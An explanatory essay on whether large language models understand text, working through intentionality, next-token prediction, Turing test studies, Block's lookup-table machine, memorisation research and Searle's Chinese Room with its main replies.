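# Does a language model understand text as a reader does? The model compared with a printed page and a human conversation partner

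## What is being compared

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Programs such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about documents, summarise novels and hold conversations. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists disagree about whether they understand any of it. A printed page carries meaning too, but nobody thinks it has a mind, whereas a person who reads the page or talks about it does have one. Much of the disagreement is about whether the model is more like the page or the person, and in what respect.

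A printed study guide includes this short paragraph: "Ines left her umbrella at the bakery. Halfway home it began to rain and she turned back, but the baker had already pulled down the shutter." The question is why Ines turned back, and the guide's answer pages have the line "To fetch her umbrella." A friend who reads the paragraph gives the same answer, and so does a chat model, a language model used as an assistant. The paragraph never states the reason, so the answer had to come from somewhere else.

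The study guide's author read the paragraph, worked out the reason and wrote it down. If someone changes the umbrella in the paragraph to a wallet, the guide's printed answer is still "umbrella". The friend would now say "wallet" and, if asked, could add that Ines probably went home without it. A competent chat model would do the same, so in this respect it is closer to the friend than to the page. It is harder to tell whether the model's process is anything like the friend's, and the wording of its answer gives little help.

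People often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the model understands the paragraph about Ines, which calls for a comparison with a human reader. The second is whether the sentence the model writes comes from a mind, as the line in the guide comes from its author's. For that question, we compare the model with the page and with a conversation partner, who answers questions and can stand by what they say.

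The answers can differ. A tourist can order a coffee by reading a sentence aloud from a phrasebook without understanding a word of it. A system might conceivably keep good track of Ines and her umbrella without aiming to tell anybody anything. With a model, it is also unclear whose mind is in question. The candidates include the people who wrote its training text, its developers, the model itself, and the character, meaning the person-like speaker that the model produces in a conversation.

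### Aboutness, original and derived

Philosophers call the aboutness of thoughts and words "intentionality". *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) gives three examples: a name is about its bearer, the lines on a map are about streets, and the needle of a petrol gauge is about the petrol in the tank. An intentional state is a mental state, such as a belief or a desire, that is about something. On some theories, a system can have intentional states without being conscious.

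The word is easily confused with "intention". An intention, the aim to do or say something, is one kind of intentional state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* distinguishes it from beliefs and hopes by its special role in bringing about action. Ines's belief that her umbrella is at the bakery and her plan to fetch it are both intentional states, but only the plan is an intention.

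Speakers also have communicative intentions, which are aims to convey a particular content to an audience. On a well-known account that Speaks describes, what a speaker means depends on the beliefs she intends her audience to form by recognizing that intention. Critics reply that people use language without any such aim in private thought, and sometimes in ordinary talk. If the critics are right, lacking communicative intentions would not by itself make a language model's sentences meaningless.

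A book's sentences are about things, yet a book has no mind. Books therefore look like a counterexample to the old thesis that only minds have intentionality, or aboutness. Tim Crane's *Intentionality* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual reply that a book's intentionality is derived from the states of mind of the author and readers who interpret its sentences. Original intentionality, which thoughts usually have, belongs to a thing in its own right. The line in the study guide clearly has derived intentionality, but the status of the chat model's line is disputed. The dispute matters because Crane thinks it would be natural to say that a computer with original intentionality had a mind. He allows an exception for the view, held by some philosophers, that intentionality comes from causal patterns in nature. On that view, things without minds might have it.

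Grounding is the connection between words and the things they are about, for instance through perception or action. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the grounding problem in 1990 with the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. A model that learns from text alone seems to be in the same position. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that such a model is still connected to the world, because cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's internal states. They add that many models now also take in images, which weakens any argument that depends on text being the only input. Whether a causal connection through other people's writing is enough for grounding depends on one's theory of meaning.

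### Three senses of "understand"

Someone who says that a model understands the paragraph may mean that it uses words competently, paraphrasing, continuing and answering in apt, well-formed sentences. They may mean that it grasps what the text says about the world and correctly represents how Ines, the rain and the closed shop are related. Psychologists call such a representation in a reader's mind a situation model. Or they may mean that it consciously experiences the meaning, as a reader does when a sentence suddenly makes sense.

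In people the three usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but brain research gives reason to separate them. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the brain's language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. These areas seem to process the wording without checking it against the world. Severe damage to them can also leave a person's conceptual thinking intact. Casto and colleagues propose that deep understanding happens when the language areas pass information to other systems, such as those that model places, objects and other people's minds. This is still a hypothesis, with firm evidence for only a few of the systems. The paper likens the language areas working alone to early language models such as GPT-2, and leaves open how far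 the comparison holds for later ones.

The brain can also process words in some depth while a person is unconscious. Katlowitz and colleagues (2026) played clips from podcasts and educational videos to patients under general anaesthesia while recording from the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. According to ScienceAlert, the activity distinguished nouns, verbs and adjectives and anticipated upcoming words. Following a story requires more than this, and the recordings cannot show that any patient understood what the podcasts were about.

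A correct answer about Ines therefore shows competent use of words, at least on this occasion. It is modest evidence of grasp, because a model may have met very similar questions in training and may fail when the details change in an unfamiliar way. It shows almost nothing about experience. Equally, being sure that no language model is conscious does not show that none of them can keep track of an umbrella. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, similarly distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding of human beings.

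### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it computes the probability that this token comes next, given all those before it:

P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, "be" should receive a high probability. The system picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the whole computation again. It produces the answer "To fetch her umbrella" this way, one token at a time. The system often picks from several likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, so the same question can get differently worded answers.

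The computation takes place in a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple numerical operations. Each token enters as a list of numbers that at first contains no information about the tokens around it. A mechanism called attention then updates each list with information from earlier tokens, weighted by how relevant they are. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model has to connect "it" with "class". In the bakery paragraph, attention can connect "she" with "Ines" in the same way. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's list to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

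A network's internal activity is the set of numbers it computes while processing a particular text. These numbers last only for that computation, unlike the network's weights, which are the stored settings that hold what it has learned. Researchers can examine the activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from it. They can also alter the activity directly and see whether the output changes, which matters because a probe may find information that the model never uses.

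Developers set the weights by training the network on existing text, often trillions of words in all. They adjust the weights again and again so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. This produces a base model, which continues text. Given the paragraph about Ines and the question, a base model might answer, or it might produce four more comprehension questions, since worksheets often list several in a row. To make a chat model, developers train the base model further on examples of good replies and on people's rankings of its answers. Lin stresses that this further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a polite filter to a neutral base model. Developers also train many of the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, although Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the soundness of those steps can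 have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right.

### "It only predicts the next word"

A language model learns to predict the next word in the main phase of its training. People often conclude from this that it cannot understand anything, an inference that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They argue that it overlooks the later training, which shapes the model for purposes other than prediction, and that it treats the objective that formed a system as a complete account of what the system does. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) quotes an earlier comparison of theirs, in which they say nobody would accept that brains cannot think just because their activity can be described as a collection of neural firings.

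The training objective is also harder to meet than it seems. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" amounts to a small exercise in logic. Similarly, one good method of predicting the word after "To fetch her" is to keep track of what Ines left behind. Training is not guaranteed to find that method, because the objective rewards accurate prediction however the network achieves it.

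Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could still determine from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When researchers altered that activity to "flip" a square, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The network had learned to track the state of the game, although it was trained only to predict moves. Later work suggests that it relies more on a large collection of local rules of thumb than on one coherent procedure, and Othello is far more orderly than the everyday world.

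In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) base their argument on function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers adapted it for play. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and it did not become a lubricant just because people use it as one, since nobody adapted it for that purpose. On this view, chat models resemble Play-Doh because developers have trained them further to answer questions and give advice. The argument works less well for base models, which have not had this further training. It also does not show that chat models understand text, since a thing can gain a new function without gaining any understanding, as Play-Doh did.

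Exposing the fallacy removes a bad argument against understanding, but it doesn't show that models understand. A sceptic can still try to show that a system of this design cannot do some particular task, and mathematicians have proved limits on what such networks can compute under certain conditions. Or the sceptic can argue from the trained model's failures that it does little more than match familiar patterns. Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), argue that models do achieve some kinds of understanding, but accept that memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts operate alongside more sophisticated mechanisms in the same model. If so, whether a model understands may vary from task to task, and we cannot tell from the training objective which mechanism produced a given reply.

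### The main positions

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that a system that learns from linguistic form alone cannot learn meaning. Bibliotechnism is the view that language models are cultural technologies like books and libraries, without beliefs, desires or intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things because they belong to chains of use that lead back to those things. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another, and that a model can learn those relations from text.

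Other positions concern the model's own states. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models have internal states that represent the world, but consider it unsettled whether models have beliefs and desires. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever maintain that models literally answer questions and therefore have the beliefs and intentions that answering requires. Lin treats models as simulators of discourse that have functional understanding but no unified beliefs or intentions. Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus that current models are unlikely to be conscious, though researchers disagree about whether the obstacle is the models' present design or their lack of a living body.

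## Plato's written speeches and Block's table of conversations

### Two complaints about writing

People compared texts with conversation partners long before there were computers. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates says that writing is like painting. Painted figures look alive but stay silent when someone asks them a question. Written words seem to come from an intelligent speaker, yet if you question them about their meaning, "they always say only one and the same thing". Socrates also complains that a text reaches both people who understand it and people who have no interest in it, and cannot adapt to either. When someone attacks it unfairly, it "always needs its father to help it", where the father is its author.

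Both complaints apply to the study guide with the paragraph about Ines. Its answer is "To fetch her umbrella", and a pupil who wonders why she didn't buy another one will find nothing more on the page. If a teacher calls the answer wrong, a person has to defend it.

The first complaint does not apply to a chat model, which gives the pupil a new answer to the new question. It can also put the answer in simpler words for a seven-year-old, which deals with part of the second complaint. The rest of the second complaint is about authorship. Suppose someone asks a chat model what Plato meant by comparing writing to painting, and then objects that the comparison is unfair to painters. The model can defend the comparison, perhaps well, but only as a reader, working from the text and from what other people have written about it. Plato could have withdrawn the comparison or explained a purpose that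 he never wrote down. A human teacher has the same limitation as the model, so here the model is no worse off than any other reader of someone else's book. But the model's own sentences have no other author to consult, and whether a chatbot can vouch for them is a question about it as a conversation partner.

David Gunkel, in *Does Writing have a Future?*, quotes Plato's first complaint and calls texts written by language models "literally unauthorized", since no living voice answers for them. Gunkel does not regard this as a defect. Following the critic Roland Barthes, he argues that readers make the meaning of every text and that the author is a social invention. If he is right, a model's answer can be meaningful even though nobody meant anything by it. But its meaning would then be no evidence of a mind behind it, because readers could give meaning to any string of words they could interpret.

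Shortly before his complaints, Socrates teases Phaedrus for caring who is speaking. He says people in the old days were content to listen to an oak or a rock as long as it told the truth. That attitude is sensible for someone who only wants to know why Ines turned back, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the thing answering has a mind.

### Passing for a person

Writing cannot answer new questions, and Descartes thought that the ability to answer them was the mark of a mind. Millière and Buckner quote his claim that no machine could conceivably give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing turned this idea into a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the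 interrogator would go wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figures people often quote as the pass mark, five minutes and 70 percent, belong to a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

In the usual modern version, the interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 such games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The players, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, took turns as interrogator and human witness. Interrogators saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes to reach a verdict. The researchers also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that people could spot a weak machine.

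The researchers told every language model in its prompt that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules and some recent news. In some games they added a persona, asking the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants and 396 games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

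| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

A machine passes if interrogators find the human no more than 50 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. All three models with the persona passed. Across the two five-minute studies, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73 percent of games, so they found it more convincing than the real people it competed against. Without the persona, they chose it in 36 percent of games.

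Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, whereas Turing had imagined questions about chess or mathematics. They often based their verdicts on style. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. In a larger project, *Turing-like tests for language and vision*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected 72,191 judgements of people and 37 AI systems on tasks that included conversation, word association and describing images. They report that the gap between humans and AI is narrowing, a more cautious claim than saying that AI passes the test.

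The persona prompt raises the question of whether the model or the prompt's writers deserve the credit. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what appearing human takes. People figured that out for them and wrote it into the prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some kind of instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Their reply is partly fair, since the prompt describes a character but the model still has to produce every sentence the character says.

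### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses an imaginary machine to argue that a machine might pass all such tests and still not think. He rejects the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

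Block knew that judges can be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, the program he had invented. But Block's argument does not depend on gullibility, because he supposes that we have an objective way to tell which replies are sensible, and describes a machine that gives only sensible replies.

English has a finite number of words, so the number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is also finite, though enormous. A very large team of programmers could go through them and keep those in which the second party always replies sensibly. To make the replies sound like one person's, the programmers might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They could then record these conversations on tape and give the tape to a simple machine.

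The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is over. The printed study guide fails when Ines's umbrella is changed to a wallet, but this machine would not, because the programmers have recorded that conversation as well.

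Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are excellent, but we can't judge from them how well he plays. Block concludes that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, because how a system produces its replies also matters. He calls this view psychologism.

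Block thinks his argument leaves room for intelligent machines, even though programmers make them. A machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as ours belongs to us although our parents helped to produce it. It could also be intelligent without working as we do. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

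The table is unintelligent because it only finds a match and copies out the next line. Block adds in a footnote that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. By his standard, learning from other people's words does not disqualify a system from being intelligent, provided that it does something more demanding with them than play them back. This standard also applies to language models, which people often dismiss as echoes of the text they learned from.

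Another objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations of a hundred sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the claim so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block replies that this amendment concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine.

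### Why a language model is not the table

The size of the table is no threat to Block's argument, but it matters a great deal when the question is whether ChatGPT is such a table. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a short conversation of 500 tokens, about a page of text. The number of possible strings is

50,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10^(500 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^(500 × 4.69897) ≈ 10²³⁴⁹

Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ made sense, about 10¹³⁴⁹ would remain. Block also describes a machine that needs less storage. It stores a tree of conversations with a single reply at each point, so the tree branches only on the interrogator's words. If the interrogator writes half of the 500 tokens, the tree still has about 10¹¹⁷⁵ branches.

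No training set comes close to these numbers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Text of that length contains at most 15 trillion different stretches of 500 tokens, or roughly 10¹³, so almost every possible conversation is missing from it.

The model could not store its training text in full. Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can store by training small models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could store about 29 billion bits, or one five-hundredth of a bit per training token. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, but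 it would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the full text to fit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate of about 2 bits per parameter.

When Morris and colleagues used ordinary text instead, the models memorised it until they reached their capacity. The amount they stored about particular passages then fell as they began to learn patterns common to many. This fits the evidence, cited by Millière and Buckner, that language models produce text that is not in their training data.

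Models do memorise some passages word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tests 14 models whose developers have published the weights, using 200 books. It measures how probable a model makes the exact next 50 tokens of a book, given the 50 before them. Most of the models did poorly on many of the books, but the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books, and a few from beginning to end. When such a model continues one of those books, it does something close to what Block's machine does with its tape. A person who recites a poem by heart does something similar, and we don't conclude from the recital that the person has no mind.

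It can also be hard to tell whether a particular answer comes from memory. Morris and colleagues mention a model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰. The digits would be the same whether the model had stored the number or calculated it.

A sceptic can therefore argue that the model is a compressed table rather than a literal one. Block anticipated something similar when he suggested that a relatively small set of recorded conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well in a Turing test as most people do, since people get bored and misread things. In the modern version of this worry, as Millière and Buckner describe it, models interpolate, which means they handle cases similar enough to their training examples and fail on others. As evidence, sceptics point out that a superficial change in a task's wording can make a model's performance collapse.

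This objection is much better than the literal one, and the counting argument does not answer it. A system too small to store every answer must use regularities of some sort, but they might be shallow. Another high score in a Turing test would not settle the matter either, because five minutes of small talk stay close to what the training text covers. Millière and Buckner recommend carefully controlled tests with new material and studies of the mechanisms inside the model.

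If those studies went well for the models, Block's reason for calling his machine unintelligent, that it only finds a match and copies, would plainly not apply to them. It hardly applies now, since a model computes each reply from the whole conversation and usually has no stored reply to copy. Yet Block did not think that avoiding the table's fault was enough to make a system intelligent. Near the end of his paper he imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It stores no conversations, and it would answer any question as you would. Block thinks that when you would be doing philosophy, the computer would only be calculating the movements of particles to imitate you.

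That verdict is much less certain than the one about the table. Somebody could reasonably hold that an exact enough simulation of a person thinking is itself thinking, and Block admits that he has only sketched his case. He says that intelligence needs "richness" of information processing and wishes he could say more about what that means. Without a fuller account of this richness, we can reject his reason for denying intelligence to language models, but we still have no proof that they have minds.

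## Searle's Chinese Room and questions about a story

Block's machine copies out replies that people have already written. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University built programs that instead answered questions about stories by using general knowledge they had been given about everyday events to work out what a story left unsaid. Some researchers thought these programs understood the stories. The philosopher John Searle invented the Chinese Room to argue that they did not, and that no program could understand anything merely by running.

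### How a program filled the gaps in a restaurant story

Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, calls a piece of this stored knowledge a script. His restaurant script has roles for a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier, and its four scenes are entering, ordering, eating and leaving. In the ordering scene the customer receives a menu, looks at it, decides and tells the waitress. Each action makes the next one possible. Words such as "restaurant" and "diner" activate the script only when somebody wants a meal, so "Fuel oil was delivered to the restaurant" should not activate it.

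The Yale program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) matched the sentences of a story to actions in the script and added the actions in between. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* describes a story in which John orders lobster, gets it quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story never mentions eating or paying, but SAM could answer that John ate lobster and that John paid the bill. When someone asked whether John had enjoyed the lobster, it answered "Probably". For some "why" questions, it used a small hierarchy of goals with eating at the top. Because getting a menu serves the goal of ordering, SAM explained that the hostess gave John a menu so that he could order.

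The lecture slides *Understanding Connected Text* describe another of SAM's stories, in which John asks for a hamburger, it comes burnt, and he leaves. SAM answered that John had not paid, because he was angry that the hamburger was overdone. The story mentions neither his anger nor the bill.

SAM could not interpret events that its scripts didn't cover. In Lehnert's example, a waiter drops a hamburger on the floor on the way from the kitchen, and John eats it. A person would guess that John had not seen it fall, but SAM could not infer this. It also could not have explained why Ines turned back for her umbrella unless somebody had written a script about leaving things in shops. To handle such cases, Schank's group was working on more general knowledge of plans and goals, which people would also have to write by hand. Another script program, FRUMP, misinterpreted the headline "Pope's death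 shakes the Western Hemisphere" as a report of an earthquake.

Searle could have attacked the programs for mistakes like these. He chose instead to suppose that they worked perfectly.

### The man who follows the rules

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He does not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. In his example, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People say no when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, and Schank's program would give the same answer.

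Searle then imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and could not tell Chinese writing from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he returns answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. To someone outside the room, the two sets of answers are equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

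The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the core of the argument in three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" limits what the argument can prove. If the argument works, it shows that running a program is not enough for understanding, but a machine might still understand for some other reason. Searle accepts this, since he thinks brains are machines and that creatures made of different material might have minds if their material had the same causal powers as a brain.

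Searle gave a more general version of the argument in 1984. Programs are purely formal, in that they operate on symbols by their shape, not their meaning. Minds have contents. For example, a belief that it is raining is about the rain. Form alone, which Searle calls syntax, is not enough to produce content, which he calls semantics. Programs alone are therefore not enough to produce minds. The room is meant to support the claim about syntax and semantics, because the man in it has all the syntax but doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

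The answers that leave the room mean something to people who read Chinese. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle traces the meaning of all language back to the mind or brain, so he regards the meaning of these answers as derived. On this view, a computer's output has only the meaning its programmers and users give it, like the line "To fetch her umbrella" in the printed study guide. Searle compares talk of a computer's understanding to saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He says the computer's understanding is "zero", not partial like his own understanding of German.

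Searle adds that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, so nobody should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. This comparison assumes that understanding is like rain, which is what he needs to prove. His critics think understanding is more like chess, where a checkmate in a simulated game is still a real checkmate.

### Could the whole room understand?

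According to the systems reply to Searle's argument, the whole system understands Chinese. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, make the same point about brains: "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does".

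Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which symbol meant hamburger. Searle also objects that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers show understanding is the point in dispute. He adds that if processing information were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

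In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy uses the names Jekyll and Hyde to explain what is wrong with the memorising answer. Mr Hyde is the man, and Dr Jekyll is the Chinese conversation he carries out in his head. McCarthy thinks that Jekyll understands Chinese if certain other conditions for understanding are met, although everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't. Daniel Dennett, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, similarly accuses Searle of a category mistake, since nobody had claimed that the bits of paper gave the man any new powers.

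David Cole points out that if people outside the room asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not describe Searle. A program might also answer questions in Korean, and those answers might express different memories and opinions and deny any knowledge of Chinese. Cole concludes that any mind the program created would be distinct from the man who ran it, a view philosophers call the virtual mind reply. Applied to a chatbot, it suggests that the character might understand even if the computer does not.

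These replies show that Searle's argument is incomplete, because the man's ignorance does not establish that nothing else in the room understands. Having him memorise the rules does not solve the problem, since one head might contain more than one thinker. But Searle is right that good answers do not establish that anything in the room understands. Block's table of conversations would produce equally good ones. Block was nevertheless among the first to press the systems reply against Searle, because he objected to the table and not to machines in general.

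### A robot with a man inside

Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. Most people learned this by seeing or eating one, or by hearing others talk about them. The supporters therefore propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and wheels, and letting it learn as a child does.

Searle puts himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some of those he sends out move its legs, but he doesn't know this and is still matching shapes. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply gives up part of strong AI, because they accept that understanding requires causal contact with the world as well as a program.

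The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted the original argument but not Searle's answer about the robot. He objected that a little man in the head may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and a hamburger, but it doesn't follow that every link would be wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was, but his objection still weakens Searle's case considerably. If the meaning of an inner symbol depends on what reliably causes it, the symbol can have meaning even though the man doesn't know those causes, just as a person can understand English even though no single neuron does.

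### Is human aboutness borrowed too?

Searle treats human thoughts as having meaning that isn't borrowed from anything else. Dennett argues that our own intentionality is derived too. One of his examples, which *Natural Teleology and Logic* retells, is a vending machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine enters a state that "means" a quarter has arrived. If the machine is shipped to Panama, where people use a coin of the same size and weight, its new owners may choose it because it can detect that coin. The same state then means something else because people are using the machine for a different job, even though the machine itself hasn't changed.

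Dennett thinks that evolution gave our inner states their functions in much the same way. If a state in a frog's brain is about flies, that is because responding to small moving things helped the frog's ancestors to feed. Nanay (2006) quotes Dennett's conclusion that human intentionality is "highly derived", in just the same way as that of robots, maps and books.

The phrase "in just the same way" is hard to accept. A map gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts about streets, but natural selection has no thoughts from which we could get ours. If our intentionality comes from selection, then intentionality can arise from a process that is not about anything, and many philosophers would call the result original. Dennett's argument still shows that being shaped by something else doesn't prevent a system from having a mind, since we were shaped by something else too.

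This matters for language models because they fall between the two cases. A model resembles the map in that people chose its training objective and wrote the text it learned from. But nobody wrote the weights or decided what each part of the network should represent. Training automatically keeps whatever reduces error, which makes it more like selection.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the use of the distinction against language models. They count the charge that ChatGPT has only derived intentionality among eight "games of lack", in which a sceptic names something that ChatGPT supposedly lacks, says that minds require it, and concludes that ChatGPT has no mind. Cappelen and Dever instead start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and conclude that either it has original intentionality or understanding doesn't require it.

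A sceptic will reject the starting point, just as Searle denies that an automatic door literally "knows" when to open. So Cappelen and Dever need their separate argument that people speak literally when they say that ChatGPT understood a question. Still, the reversal shows that the distinction between original and derived intentionality cannot settle alone whether a model understands. Someone who says that a model's intentionality is merely derived has to explain why training on human text disqualifies it, when a child also learns words from other people.

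### From written rules to trained weights

Searle wrote about programs whose knowledge programmers entered by hand. No one writes a restaurant script into a language model, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the paragraphs a model produces may contain things its own programmers did not know. Searle expected his argument to hold despite such changes. He said that it did not depend on the details of Schank's programs, and that a person could follow any formal rules without understanding.

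Searle is right that a person could, in principle, run a language model by hand. The rule book would hold the weights, and the man would multiply and add without learning any Chinese. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token, or about 16 billion steps. At one step a second, without sleep, he would need about 500 years to produce one token.

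Searle's premise that he could run the program without understanding Chinese therefore applies to a trained network as well as to SAM. The systems reply also applies to the network, and with greater force. SAM's rules referred to menus and waitresses in a code that its programmers could read, but a man working through the network's weights sees only numbers. A pattern that represents the burnt hamburger might be spread over millions of them, so his failure to notice it tells us very little about whether it is there.

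Searle considered a similar case, a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes arranged like the neurons, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. Searle can no longer rely on his own experience of not understanding, so he has to rely on the intuition that water pipes don't think. An alien might have the same intuition about brain tissue.

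The Churchlands accept that SAM's kind of program understands nothing, but they think that networks like the brain's work differently. They compare Searle to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Steven Pinker draws the same lesson about the room's speed. Tim Maudlin replies that slowness violates no known condition on thinking, and that the existence of aliens a thousand times quicker than us would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Maudlin seems right. The 500-year token is a reason to distrust our intuitions about the room, including the intuition that its slowness rules out understanding.

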